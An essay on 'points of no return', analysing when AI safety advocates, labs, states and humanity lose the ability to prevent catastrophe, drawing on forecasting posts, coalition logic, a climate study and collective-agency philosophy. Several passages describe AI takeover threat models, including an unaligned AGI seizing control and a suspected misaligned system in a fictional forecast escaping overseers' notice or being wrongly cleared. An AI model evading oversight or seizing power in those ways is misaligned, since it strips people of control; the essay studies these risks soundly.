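# Points of no return for AI labs, governments and humanity as a whole

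## What a point of no return is and why it depends on whose it is

A point of no return is the time after which someone can no longer do much to change an outcome. Pilots use the phrase for the place on a flight beyond which the plane no longer has enough fuel to return to where it took off. If the airfield ahead is open, the passengers will never know they passed it, because only the pilot's options have changed. A plane with bigger tanks on the same route reaches that point further out, or never.

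People who study the risks of artificial intelligence borrowed the phrase for a similar reason. Many of them worry about AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended and grow so powerful that people cannot correct or stop them. If that happens, the last chance to prevent it will have come earlier, possibly much earlier. A plan that starts to work only after that chance has passed will be too late, even if people have not yet lost control.

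### Kokotajlo's definition

In *The date of AI Takeover*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people choosing careers should plan around "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Many plan instead around the day of an AI takeover, when AI systems hold firm political control of the world, give people orders and monopolize violence. Kokotajlo argued that the ability to reduce the risk could be lost years before the usual milestones, such as the world economy doubling in four years or a company deploying a superhuman system. Someone who expects a takeover in fifteen years may therefore not have time for a six-year doctorate followed by a slow climb to a senior post. Dozens of later forum posts on AI forecasting link to this one.

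He gave three examples of how it could already be too late while people still run everything.

Suppose a project has built a superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can) and keeps it in a "box", cut off from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue the goals its makers want. Other projects will soon build and release their own version, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system would be strong enough to oppose theirs. The released system might take years to conquer the world, but on Kokotajlo's account the point of no return has already passed while the first AGI is still in its box.

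Or suppose there is no superhuman system at all, just a great many weak and narrow ones spread through the economy and speeding it up. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. By now they make so much money that the political opposition to slowing down, or to keeping AI out of positions of power, is too strong to beat. The people who worried about this wish they had done the research sooner, or built a political movement back when the opposition was weaker. (Readers of the post went on to argue over whether making AI risk a political issue would help at all.)

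The remaining example requires even less capable AI. In it, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but that has been enough to ruin public reasoning in the places that matter. Every question has become tribal. Governments and AI projects listen to the factions with the most money and data, and therefore the best persuasion tools, and nobody can get them to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo added a variant in which the people trying to reduce the risk have fallen apart as a community, or have become worse at finding the truth and choosing good plans. In that variant, the outside world might be as open to influence as ever, but the group can no longer take advantage of it.

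Kokotajlo said that Toby Ord had already made basically the same point. Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, had told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he put the chance of humanity losing its long-term potential this century at one in six. He counted extinction, the permanent collapse of civilization, and cases like climate change, where the effects arrive so late that people could be past the point of no return well before the worst of the harm. He said that one should "focus on the time of action", and when Koehler pressed him, he gave the clearer example of an asteroid. The critical moment is the last one at which people could have launched a mission to deflect it or begun storing enough food to live through the impact. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens at that moment, before anyone dies.

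In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), another podcast interview from that spring, Ord described humanity's potential as the set of all the futures that its actions could still bring about. A catastrophe permanently shrinks that set to a few poor options. If humanity can no longer deflect the asteroid or survive its impact, the set has already shrunk, even though nothing looks different yet.

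Kokotajlo and Ord agree about timing but mean different groups by "we". Ord asks when humanity runs out of options, while Kokotajlo asks when a fairly small group of worried people runs out of influence, which can happen while humanity as a whole still has plenty of options.

### The falling ball

During LessWrong's yearly review of old posts, one reader of *The date of AI Takeover* agreed that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but was annoyed by nearly everything else in the post. In the comments, the reader accused Kokotajlo of the mind projection fallacy, which means mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world.

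The argument runs on a falling ball. A ball of one kilogram drops, gaining 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. When does it become too late to stop it from hitting the ground? There is no answer yet, because the question leaves out what anyone has to stop it with. Now add a net that can hold anything with a momentum (mass times speed) below some limit X. After *t* seconds the ball's momentum is 9.8 × *t*, so the net stops being of any use at *t* = X / 9.8 seconds. (The reviewer called X a force, but the sum only works if it is a momentum.)

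If the ball is dropped from 122.5 metres, it lands after five seconds, ignoring air resistance. A net with a momentum limit of 19.6 can't catch it after two seconds, when it still has more than a hundred metres to fall. A net with twice that limit can catch it for up to four seconds. A net with a limit of 50 can catch it at any height, because it lands with a momentum of 49, so the owner of that net has no point of no return before the ground. The ball and its path are the same in all three cases, and the answers differ only because the nets do.

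The reviewer concluded from this that nobody can decide how strong a net to use by first finding the date when it becomes too late, because that date depends on the net. Planning backwards from a point of no return as if it were a fixed feature of the future is therefore circular.

Kokotajlo agreed with almost all of this but denied having made the mistake. He had written in the post's first sentence that the ability at stake belonged to a "we", which might be a group or even a single person, with some present influence that could shrink drastically. Another reader defended him by citing the same sentence. The reviewer was not satisfied and moved to a different argument, which I think Kokotajlo's defenders found harder to answer.

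The reviewer wrote that influence in the real world is complicated, and that there is no reason to expect it to vanish at an identifiable moment. It would be surprising if it did, and would need explaining. A pessimist about alignment should think that most of the loss has already happened, in many small pieces: some when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A historian could give a date for a takeover, but not for the moment when it became too late.

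Kokotajlo answered that he had meant to rule this out by definition. He measured loss against the influence that people have *now*. Even if they had far more five years ago, their point of no return is still ahead of them, when they lose most of the little they have left.

Another participant defended the date as a simplified model. In the film *Armageddon*, the crew have to blow up the asteroid early enough for it to miss the Earth, so their deadline comes before the impact. The participant argued that planners need some idea of a similar point between the present and the end of the world, because people who assume that their influence will last until the final day will make nonsensical plans. The reviewer accepted this but said that an author should label a simplified model as one. Kokotajlo said he would gladly add the label if the post got further in the review, though he doubted that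 it would improve the post much.

The reviewer is right that "point of no return" is incomplete on its own, but a date that depends on the net is still a matter of fact. Once somebody names the net, "two seconds" is as solid a fact about the ball as the moment it lands. Two people with different nets can give different dates and both be correct. This does not resolve the worry about gradual loss. Unlike a net, which either holds or breaks, political influence is rarely lost all at once, so anyone who wants a date has to say how much loss is enough.

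### What has to be named

The phrase "point of no return" has a definite meaning once we specify the actor, the actions open to that actor, the outcome, and how large a loss counts.

The actor is whoever's remaining ability is in question, whether a person, a community, a company, a state or all of humanity. In a version of Kokotajlo's boxed AGI example with invented dates, three companies are each close to a superhuman system that none of them can align, and the first release will come on 1 December. An outside researcher who would need a year to win over the three chief executives passed her point of no return on 1 December of the year before. The three executives acting together can call off all three releases in a day, so they have until 30 November. A single executive can cancel her own release whenever she likes, but the other two companies will go ahead, so she lost the power to prevent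 the outcome on the day a second company became able to cause it without her.

Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he didn't think handling dangerous powers would be that hard in "a single player game", where one could simply take more care over developing them. But when one country holds off, others may run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk.

A point of no return depends on the action as much as on the actor. In Ord's asteroid example, the deadline for deflecting the asteroid is different from the deadline for storing food. Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that no known deflection method would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres across has about a thousand times the mass of one that is one kilometre across, so it is about a thousand times harder to push off course. With present methods, it has therefore never been possible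 to deflect the largest asteroids, but it might be possible to store food in time.

Whether it is too late also depends on which actions count as available. One participant in the thread under *The date of AI Takeover* argued that if "available" covers anything physically possible, it is never too late, because somebody could always type out the code of a safe superintelligence. Nobody knows what that code is, so a useful definition has to leave out actions that the actor has no way of finding.

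The same goes for dangers that the actor has no way of noticing. In a 2025 discussion of the essay *AI timelines and points of no return*, one reader argued that the real point of no return comes when a misaligned AI system can escape the notice of "even the elites", or when they notice but can no longer respond. The reader cited *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo helped to write. In one of its two endings, people come to suspect a system named Agent-4 and then clear it, and the reader placed the point of no return at that decision. If nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the reader added, the point of no return would have come earlier, with decisions such as spending too little computing power on checking whether the system was aligned. The people in charge would have had the same formal powers in both versions, but in the second they would never have had a reason to use them.

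A point of no return also depends on the outcome in question, since "AI risk" covers many. It may be too late to stop a company from building a certain system but still early enough to affect who controls it. Kokotajlo later added a note to his post distinguishing points of no return caused by AI from others. He wrote that forecasts of AI progress bear only on the AI kind, but that someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also allow for nuclear war and pandemics, which could cut off their influence.

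Kokotajlo describes the size of the loss in two different ways. At the start of his post, the point of no return is the day when "we" can no longer significantly reduce the risk. By the end, it is the date when "we" have significantly less influence than before. A lone researcher may never have been able to shift the odds of catastrophe by more than a tiny amount, so she had no significant power to reduce the risk in the first place, but she can still lose most of the influence she has and so pass the point under the second definition. A large state might lose half its influence and still be able to change the outcome a great deal, so it would have passed the point under the second definition but not the first.

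Kokotajlo's habit of measuring from the present makes sense for somebody choosing a career, since nobody can use influence that is already gone. It works less well for history, because the answer to when a group of scientists or officials lost control of a technology may depend on the starting date the historian chooses. For comparing actors of very different sizes, the more useful test is whether the named actor can still make a large difference to the named outcome, with "large" defined.

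The loss also has to be permanent. Another reader of *AI timelines and points of no return* asked how political will could have a point of no return, since it can disappear and then come back. The essay's author replied that the term applies only when there is no going back. A year in which nobody will listen is at least a setback, but it may not be clear until much later whether it was a point of no return.

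### Leverage on paper and leverage in practice

Leverage is how much an actor's available actions could change the outcome. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the leverage of working on scenarios where powerful AI arrives soon with that of working on scenarios where it arrives late. Part of the comparison is how much people could reduce takeover risk in each. One reason it gives for expecting a larger reduction in the slower scenarios is that people have more time to expand their resources. So leverage can rise as well as fall, and an actor with little of it today has not necessarily missed its chance.

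The captain of a ship heading for rocks has the right to order the engines stopped. This right is nominal leverage, which is power that somebody holds on paper, by law, contract or office. *Effective* leverage is the change somebody could really bring about given how others would respond. If the crew would refuse the order, the captain's effective leverage is close to zero, even though her title and legal authority are unchanged.

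A coastguard officer on shore cannot control the ship's engines, but he can radio the captain, and if she listens he may save the ship. His leverage is indirect. It works by persuading someone who still has leverage, and it can be no greater than hers. It also runs out earlier, because a loaded tanker can need several kilometres to stop, and the officer has to allow for that distance plus the time it takes to convince her. The delay between deciding or persuading and the action taking effect is the lead time. The period in which an actor still has effective leverage is its window. A captain who feels herself falling ill might use the last of her window to brief the first mate and give him the charts. This is a handoff, in which an actor uses its remaining leverage to give someone else the means or the will to act later.

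In Kokotajlo's example of narrow AI spreading through the economy, a parliament may keep its nominal leverage over AI companies, including the legal power to slow them down. But if too many members, donors and voters now depend on money from AI, the parliament will not pass a law to do so, and its effective leverage is gone. An observer who reads only the statute book would put the point of no return far too late. People may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a power that would have worked had anyone tried it. Effective leverage can only be estimated until somebody uses the power and others respond.

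Influence over the future can be lost gradually rather than on a particular day. Kokotajlo allowed that the loss might take several years and might have begun years before he wrote.

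## How actors with different powers run out of time at different dates

Suppose the effort needed to prevent some AI catastrophe doubles every year, so that prevention takes 10 × 2^*t* units in year *t*. That is 20 units in year 1, 40 in year 2, 80 in year 3 and 5,120 in year 9. A unit could be any mix of money, expertise, legal authority and public support, and all the numbers are invented. Each actor has a fixed supply of units and can prevent the catastrophe until the effort needed exceeds its supply.

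The AI safety community is the smallest actor in the model. It consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and officials whose main aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. A lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models.

| Actor | Units | Last year in which they are enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety community | 20 | 1 |
| One lab | 80 | 3 |
| One state | 640 | 6 |
| Two cooperating states | 1,280 | 7 |
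| All states together | 5,120 | 9 |

An actor with *R* units of resources runs out of time in year log₂(*R* / 10), so each doubling of its resources gives it one more year. The state has 32 times as many units as the community, so it runs out of time five years later. If the community gave all its units to the lab, the lab would have 100 units and would run out of time about four months later than it otherwise would.

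The more slowly the cost rises, the more extra time a larger actor has. If the cost quadrupled every year, the community would run out of time at year 0.5 and the state at year 3. If it rose by half every year, the community would run out at year 1.7 and the state at year 10.3.

An actor's resources may also change. If the community's resources grew by half each year while the amount needed doubled, it would have enough until year 2.4. If its resources doubled each year too, it would always have enough. The amount needed could also fall. If a public scare in year 4 brought it back down to 20 units, the community would get a second chance, and year 1 would not have been a point of no return.

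Now suppose that only two states would cooperate. The last two years in the table would then be unusable, because the last coalition that could have succeeded would have run out of time in year 7. Somebody who added up the resources of all the world's governments in year 8 would wrongly think there was a year left.

In the model, the state goes from complete success in year 6 to complete failure in year 7. This is harsher than politics, where half the necessary effort usually achieves something.

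### Acting through someone else

After year 1, the community can no longer do the job itself, but it can still try to persuade the state, which has until year 6 to do it. Suppose the state needs two years to draft a law, hire inspectors and send them out. The community then has until year 4 to persuade it. If the community loses access to the state in year 2, perhaps because a new government refuses to meet with it, its deadline moves up to year 2.

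The general rule is

P = max(D, min(A, S − L))

where P is the community's point of no return, D is the last date on which it could succeed directly, A is the date its access closes, S is the state's own date and L is the lead time. S − L is the last date on which persuading the state would do any good. The community also needs access, so the indirect route ends at A or at S − L, whichever comes first. It can still use the direct route if that lasts longer, which is why the rule takes the larger of the two results. With the numbers above, P = max(1, min(2, 4)) = 2.

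The rule helps identify what would give the community more time. If access closes in year 2, cutting the civil service's lead time from two years to one would gain the community nothing, because it would already have lost access. Keeping access open until year 5 would help, but would extend the community's deadline only to year 4. If the state needed six years to act, S − L would be zero, so access would be worthless from the start and the community would be back to its direct date of year 1.

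S has to be the date when the state's *effective* leverage runs out. A government with 640 units might be willing to commit only 160 of them to this problem, which makes its date year 4. With a lead time of two years, the community then has until year 2 to persuade it, even if the minister remains willing to listen for a decade. Persuading a state early also reduces how much it must commit, because a state won over in year 2 can act in year 4, when the job takes a quarter of its resources instead of all of them.

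An ally with more time left may have to be approached earlier than one with less. Two states acting together have until year 7, a year longer than one state alone. But if the first state needs another year and a half to bring in the second, the total lead time is three and a half years, so the community has to start by year 3.5. With one state alone, it could start as late as year 4. A lab that could act within six months would be reachable until year 2.5. If the lab is still listening then and access to the state closes in year 2, the community can approach the lab later than the state. When there are several routes, the community's point of no return is the latest date that any of them allows.

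This gives the last date on which persuasion *could* work, not how likely it is to work. The date also holds only if the state stays persuaded for the whole lead time.

### What a larger coalition can do

In the table, a bigger coalition never runs out of time before a smaller one inside it. This holds well beyond the table's numbers, provided that the coalition can act together. The result comes from a branch of logic about what groups can bring about when others may work against them. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) sets out one of the standard logics of this kind, designed for checking computer systems whose behaviour depends partly on their surroundings.

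One way to decide whether a coalition can bring about an outcome is to imagine a game between two players. The protagonist chooses the moves of everyone in the coalition, and the antagonist then chooses everyone else's. The coalition can enforce the outcome if the protagonist has a strategy that achieves it whatever the antagonist does.

In one of their examples, a train requests permission to pass through a gate at a railroad crossing, and a controller can grant the request, refuse it or put off deciding. As long as the train is outside and has no permission, the controller alone can keep it out. Neither the controller nor the train can ensure alone that the train gets through, but together they can. Once the controller has granted permission, the train can choose whether to enter. Granting permission is therefore the controller's point of no return for keeping the train out, although the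 controller can still force the train out at the next step if it enters.

*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) gives a short proof that a coalition can enforce any outcome that a smaller group inside it can enforce. Suppose the smaller group has a plan that works whatever everybody else does. If new members join, the old members can carry out the same plan and the new ones can do anything they like, because the plan already worked against every move they could make. This holds in every year, so a coalition's point of no return is never earlier than that of any group inside it.

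By the same result, if a large coalition cannot secure an outcome, no part of it can. But a coalition can succeed even if each of its members would fail alone. In Wang's example, two agents get what they want only if both choose the same particular action, which they can guarantee together but not alone. The two cooperating states in the invented model are in the same position in year 7, when each has 640 of the 1,280 units the job takes.

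If one actor cannot guarantee an outcome, it does not follow that others can prevent it. Wang uses the example of matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, one hoping for a match and the other for a mismatch. Neither can guarantee the result they want. An actor that can no longer guarantee safety may still be able to improve the odds a great deal, and if so, it has not reached its point of no return. The argument about larger coalitions also applies to odds. If a group has a plan that gives at least a 60 per cent chance of success whatever others do, any larger coalition that contains the group can use the same plan.

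When members obstruct one another, the assumption that fails is that there is a single protagonist choosing everyone's moves. It is also possible to say when obstruction does the damage. A plan that works against all outsiders works against the obstructive ones, so letting them join changes nothing unless membership gives them a new hold over the others, such as a veto. Imagine that the state with 640 units joins a pact under which nobody may act until everybody agrees, and the talks last until year 7. Alone, it could have acted in year 6. A coalition that really could act together would have told it to go ahead while the others talked. (Whether all states could ever form such a coalition is another matter.)

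A group also has to be able to use what its members know. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) describes a game in which somebody hides a ball under one of two shells. One guesser sees where it goes and chooses the shell, so she can win alone. In several earlier logics, a coalition could act only on what all its members knew. Under that rule, she can no longer win once she teams up with a second guesser who saw nothing. If the two pool what they know before acting, they can win. An international inspectorate that could use only the intelligence every member state already had would have less to act on than its best-informed member.

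Adding up units also assumes that separate actors can combine their efforts. In the logic of *Budget-Constrained Coalition Strategies with Discounting* (2021), a formal relative of the invented model, coalitions with no members in common can do this, and a coalition that can maintain some condition on one budget can also maintain it on any larger budget. But Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, object to the usual assumption that if two separate groups can each do something, they can do both things at once. They describe two men trapped by an earthquake in a laboratory with a leaking container of toxic gas and two gas masks. Each man can put on a mask whatever the other does. If there were only one mask, either man could wear it, but they could not both do so.

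Two states might likewise each count on hiring the same few hundred inspectors. Together they would then have fewer than 1,280 units and would run out of time before year 7. They would still last at least until year 6, because even in Li and Ju's weaker logic, a coalition can do anything that any of its members could do alone.

### The climate calculation

Climate research has a real calculation of the same form. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) calculates the latest year in which the world could start cutting emissions and still have a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming in 2100 below a chosen limit. It uses a simple statistical model that imitates the results of much larger climate models and runs fast enough to test thousands of possible futures. In its scenarios, emissions grow by 1 per cent a year until the cuts begin. The share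 of energy from renewable sources, which was 14 per cent in 2015, then rises at a steady rate until emissions reach zero.

| How fast the renewable share rises | Latest start for 1.5 degrees | Latest start for 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points a year | 2018 | 2035 |
| 5 percentage points a year | 2027 | 2045 |
| Instant switch | 2034 | 2051 |

In every row, people can emit 424 billion tonnes of carbon after 2015 under the 2-degree limit and 198 billion under the 1.5-degree limit. The date when time runs out varies because it also depends on how fast society can change its energy supply. For the 2-degree limit, a change of 5 percentage points a year instead of 2 makes that date ten years later.

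In the invented model, an actor can always gain another year by doubling its resources. In this one, going from 5 points a year to an instant switch gains only six more years, and no speed of change can push the deadline past 2051, because by then too much carbon is already in the air. Only a different kind of action could extend it further. If people could remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere later in the century, every date in the table would be seven to nine years later.

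The dates also depend on how much risk people will accept. If the renewable share rises by 2 points a year, the latest start is 2035 for a 67 per cent chance of staying below 2 degrees, and 2022 for a 95 per cent chance. Starting the same policy in 2040 would reduce the chance to 47 per cent. The odds fall gradually, and the point of no return is the date when they drop below a level that somebody has chosen. I think this is a fair answer to the complaint that influence rarely vanishes on an identifiable day, though it works only when someone can estimate the odds.

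Aengenheyster and colleagues say that their dates are uncertain by a few years at most. Most of their checks support this, but changing one factor in the model by 10 per cent moves the 2051 date by six to eight years. That factor scales up the warming effect of carbon dioxide to allow for other gases. The calculation starts from conditions in 2015, so its dates are not a current forecast.

A larger problem is that even the slowest policy in the table, which raised the renewable share by two percentage points a year, required more than forty times the world's actual pace. Between 2005 and 2015, the share rose only from 13.55 to 14 per cent. A society that could not speed up that much could not rely on the 2035 deadline.

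Governments would have to act even before 2035, the date by which the renewable share has to start rising. An expert commenting in the Science Media Center's *Klimawandel*, a German page of reactions to the study, points out that climate measures first need preparation and planning. If that took five years, governments would have to decide by 2030. The calculation also assumes one policy for the whole world, which no single government can adopt.

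## Whether humanity can be treated as one agent

A state that runs out of time to act loses a power it once had, but humanity has no government, so it is less clear that it ever had such a power.

Philosophers have debated whether humanity as a whole can have a moral obligation, mostly with climate change and world poverty in mind. Most of them accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. They therefore have to settle what humanity is able to do before they can say what it ought to do. This question is relevant here because a point of no return is the date when an ability is lost.

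### What makes a group an agent

When a company's board votes seven to four for a merger, the company has decided to merge, even though four directors opposed it. Peter French, who argued in the 1970s that a company can be a moral person, held that a group is an agent only if it has a corporate decision structure, meaning offices and rules that turn what particular people do into a decision of the group. Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020), allows that a world state or a worldwide federation would give humanity such a structure. It would be hard to show that humanity already has one.

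On Carol Rovane's test, which Stephanie Collins adopts in *Abilities and Obligations* (2022), a group becomes an agent once there is a commitment to rational unity, which means working towards one consistent set of beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears for the group. The test does not mention offices or rules, and the group need not be consistent yet. A cabinet that has promised lower taxes, higher spending and no new debt is still an agent if its members treat the contradiction as something they have to resolve. People contradict one another about climate change too, but nobody is trying to reconcile their opinions into a single view for humanity.

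Holly Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, sets an easier test. Somebody must set common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people must let these guide their decisions, and somebody must assign the roles. A dozen hikers who let one of them organise the search for a lost child would pass, but humanity would fail because people in general don't follow any such procedure.

Some accounts of group agency are looser still, but they were mostly meant for small groups, often ones that meet face to face. Applying them to humanity gives odd results. Wringe points out that in May 2017 Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, who led Britain's two main parties, could between them make the general election close, but that did not make them a single agent. Some disagree. Aas (2015), for example, argues in *Distributing Collective Obligation* that unorganised collections of people can be agents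 with obligations, but he does not discuss humanity as a whole.

Humanity contains group agents, such as states and companies, that may be able to act together. Maike Albertzart's *Joint Abilities* (2025) gives the example of the coalition that fought the Gulf War of 1990–91. But that coalition was much smaller than humanity, and somebody had to assemble it.

### Two meanings of "can"

Wringe argues that the sense of "can" that matters for excuses is stronger than physical possibility. In his example, someone who misses a political demonstration because he is locked in the bathroom has a good excuse, even though it was physically possible for him to attend. The excuse fails if the door is so flimsy that he could easily have knocked it down.

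In this sense, according to Lawford-Smith, someone can do something if they are able to try and would be reasonably likely to succeed. Only an agent can try, so on this account humanity, which is not an agent, cannot end poverty. Telling humanity to end poverty demands action from something that cannot act, and gives individual listeners no guidance on what to do themselves.

In her own example, three friends come across a broken-down car that takes three people to push. Two of them, who dislike the driver, sit down by the road and refuse to help. It would be good if all three pushed, but the third friend has no duty to push alone, because the car would not move, so her duty depends on what the other two do.

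Wringe replies that Lawford-Smith has overlooked a point of grammar. "The students entered the building" normally means that each student went in, but "The students surrounded the building" can be true even though no individual student surrounded it. Similarly, "They can lift the rock" can be true of several people together without being true of each of them and without making them a single agent. He calls this the "can" of plural agency, as opposed to the "can" of simple agency that Lawford-Smith describes.

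People already use the plural sense when they make excuses. Suppose a demonstration was too small to make the news, and somebody blames a handful of people who stayed home. They might answer that the crowd would still have been too small if all of them had come. This excuse is about what they could have done together, and they can offer it without being a group agent.

Blomberg and Petersson (2020) question Lawford-Smith's other premise, that only a single agent can try. Several people can arguably try to do something together, if this means that each tries to do her part in it. The two people sitting by the road are not trying in this sense, but most of humanity could try.

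### The boat and the army

Wringe's main case is a boat that starts to take on water close to land. Some of the passengers can easily swim ashore. Others are too young, old or badly hurt to swim, and will drown if the boat sinks. The crew could reach land if they had only the non-swimmers to carry, but they are too busy keeping the boat afloat to organise anyone. One swimmer jumping out would not be enough to save the boat.

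In the first variant, the swimmers have time to set up a way of deciding together. It seems clear that they should do this if they need to, decide to swim, and then go. In the second variant, they have no time, but it still seems that they ought to jump. If they stay in their seats and the others drown, they can hardly claim that they had no obligation because they could not have saved anyone. Yet on Lawford-Smith's reading, they could not have saved anyone, because they were never a group agent.

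The case of the German army in 1940 supports the opposite conclusion. Lawford-Smith had argued in an earlier paper that the soldiers could not have launched a coup against Hitler, because they had good reason to distrust one another and so had no effective way of coordinating. Wringe agrees that they could not have done so in the simple sense, but argues that they could have in the plural sense, because they would have stopped him if each of them had tried in the right way.

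Many people will feel that the soldiers had no obligation to stop Hitler, and Lawford-Smith's reading explains why. Wringe doubts this intuition, because we might expect the soldiers to be ashamed of having done nothing and think worse of them if they were not. Even if they had no obligation, he says, the reason may have been fear, the danger of betrayal, or not knowing that they had the means, none of which makes stopping Hitler impossible.

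Wringe had suggested in an earlier paper, *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (2014), that the army as an institution was to blame even if no single soldier was, because its structure or ethos helps to explain what it failed to do. The example is odd because an army is one of the most highly organised kinds of group, yet these soldiers, who could act together very well on orders from above, had no way of acting together against their leader.

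The boat example supports the plural reading and the army example supports the simple one. I think the difference is in what happens to someone who acts alone. A swimmer who jumps alone has an easy swim to shore, so she doesn't need to know what the others will do. A soldier who rebels alone will probably be shot, so he needs to know beforehand who would join him, but asking is dangerous. Adding up what people could do together is therefore a fair guide to what might happen in the boat, but a poor one in the army. Ord's remark that others may run ahead when one country holds off suggests that dangerous technologies are often more like the army case.

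### Whether people know their part

Felix Pinkert proposed two conditions for people who are not a group agent to be immediately able to do something together. Exactly one pattern of actions that would amount to doing it must stand out to them, and each relevant member must believe that the group needs her to do her part in that pattern to succeed.

Suppose two hikers find a third trapped under a fallen branch that is too heavy for one person to move. If the only way to free him is to lift the loose end together, both will see this, and they meet the conditions. If they could equally well roll the branch to the left or to the right, two patterns stand out, and they are not able to free him until one of them calls out a direction, such as "left".

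Pinkert also counts people as able to do something later if they can take a step now that will make them able to do it then. The relevant members of the group must believe that the step will have this effect and that they need to take it to become able. These steps can form a chain of any length.

Humanity appears to fail both conditions for a problem like climate change. Emissions cuts could be shared out in countless ways, and hardly anyone believes that success depends on whether she takes a particular flight. A chain of steps does not obviously help, because the people who would have to start it may not know of a first step that they believe would lead to the rest. Pinkert, however, told Wringe that he thinks humanity meets the belief requirement for many global obligations.

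In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), Anne Schwenkenbecher also makes joint action depend on what people believe. They need a common goal, and each must believe that the others will contribute. Five million people who each cut their emissions without considering the others are not acting jointly, but they would be if they did so as members of a campaign, even if the total reduction were the same. She concludes that humanity is incapable of joint action, but calls this an empirical point, since better communication or new institutions could change it.

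Collins objects to Pinkert's first condition because having several ways to succeed should not make a group *less* able to succeed. Wringe challenges the belief condition with the example of rescuers who pull a whole crew out of the water, one sailor at a time. At the start, none of them believes that they can save everybody, and at each stage they see only how to reach the next person. If they save the whole crew, and would have done so in a range of similar circumstances, then surely they were able to do it from the start. They might even have done it with only the hope of succeeding.

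He also thinks the belief condition would make obligations too easy to escape. If a group can do only what its members believe they can do, then anyone can reduce the group's obligations, and her own share of them, by spreading pessimism. Someone who wanted to avoid making sacrifices for the climate would only have to convince everybody that the plan would fail.

This is a good argument about blame, but it tells us less about what will happen. Rescuers who have given up do not rescue anyone, whatever they were obliged to do. If the gloom has spread far enough, a group may have kept its ability in Wringe's sense and have no effective leverage at all. It may also get that leverage back if somebody cheers it up in time. (Claims that the political will to control AI is missing raise the same problem.)

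### Abilities without obligations

Most philosophers who credit humanity with abilities credit it with obligations as well. Collins accepts the abilities and rejects the obligations.

On her analysis, a group that is not an agent can produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of group behaviour that would robustly secure that outcome. "Robustly" means that the pattern would work in a range of similar circumstances, not just by luck. Nobody has to know about the pattern or believe in it.

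She gives three reasons for saying that the ability belongs to the group. First, a mob can storm the Capitol only if its members act at roughly the same time, which none of them can bring about alone. Second, the group can keep its ability when its members' individual abilities change. If one person can no longer afford to fly and another acquires the means to cut down trees, humanity is still able to make the Earth uninhabitable. Third, describing the group can explain more than describing each member separately. The price of milk settles at a standard level because of how everybody's buying and selling fits together, which a list of individual purchases would not show.

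Her account makes it hard to blame inability for what is really a lack of will. She says humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. This will not happen, but it might if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. On her account, humanity also has the abilities of any smaller group inside it, in line with the result about larger coalitions.

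Collins's requirement that success be robust is meant to exclude flukes. Fifty random philosophers at a conference don't have the ability to all hit the bull's-eye tonight, because even if they did, it would be luck. Albertzart responds with a case in which only one player needs to hit it, and each has a one in a hundred chance. Fifty players then have about a 40 per cent chance of success, and five hundred have more than 99 per cent. Success is now robust, so Collins's analysis seems to imply that this group of very poor players has the ability to hit the bull's-eye.

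For Albertzart, an ability is something its owner can choose to use. On this view, a crowd that nobody directs can cause things only in the way that smoking can cause cancer. Collins does not require this kind of control. She holds that humanity has the ability to wreck the climate in the same sense that it has the ability to protect it, and that it can wreck the climate without anyone having chosen to.

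*Getting Our Act Together* (Schwenkenbecher 2021) gives a definition that lies between the two. It requires that people be able, at least in principle, to combine their actions intentionally. Collins finds this too strict, because some outcomes come about only if nobody is aiming at them. That is a fair point about milk prices, but it has less force when the outcome is preventing a catastrophe, which people will rarely do by accident.

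Collins argues that humanity has no obligations, because obligations exist to guide decisions and humanity cannot make decisions. We make demands of adults, companies and states, which can decide whether to comply, but not of infants or volcanoes.

She considers several ways in which humanity might seem to decide something. If every human being resolved to halt climate change, that would be billions of decisions, each under the control of the person who made it. A majority could not decide for the rest without a rule allowing it to, and having such a rule would imply the commitment that makes a group an agent. If people argued on an internet forum until they all agreed, each of them would still be making up her own mind.

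In Collins's view, even conditional promises do not amount to a group decision. If one friend says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other says "Then I will", their statements together settle what both will do. Collins compares this to a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does. What he does depends on both drivers' decisions, but they have not decided anything as a group.

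If a voice from the sky ordered humanity to halt climate change, anyone listening would feel that she was being told to do more than she could. Collins thinks the world's ills give each agent obligations, but only to do what is within that agent's reach.

### When time runs out for humanity

On the plural reading of "can", humanity's point of no return is the last moment when some combination of actions available to people would still prevent the outcome. This point tends to come late because the definition leaves out the time people would need to agree. The closest case in the climate calculation is the instant switch to renewable energy, which could be delayed longer than any slower policy.

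On the simple reading, humanity has no point of no return because it has never been able to act as one agent. Until a body exists that can decide for humanity, only existing agents, such as labs and governments, have points of no return. If such a body is created, it will have a limited time to act, and that time can run out as it can for any state.

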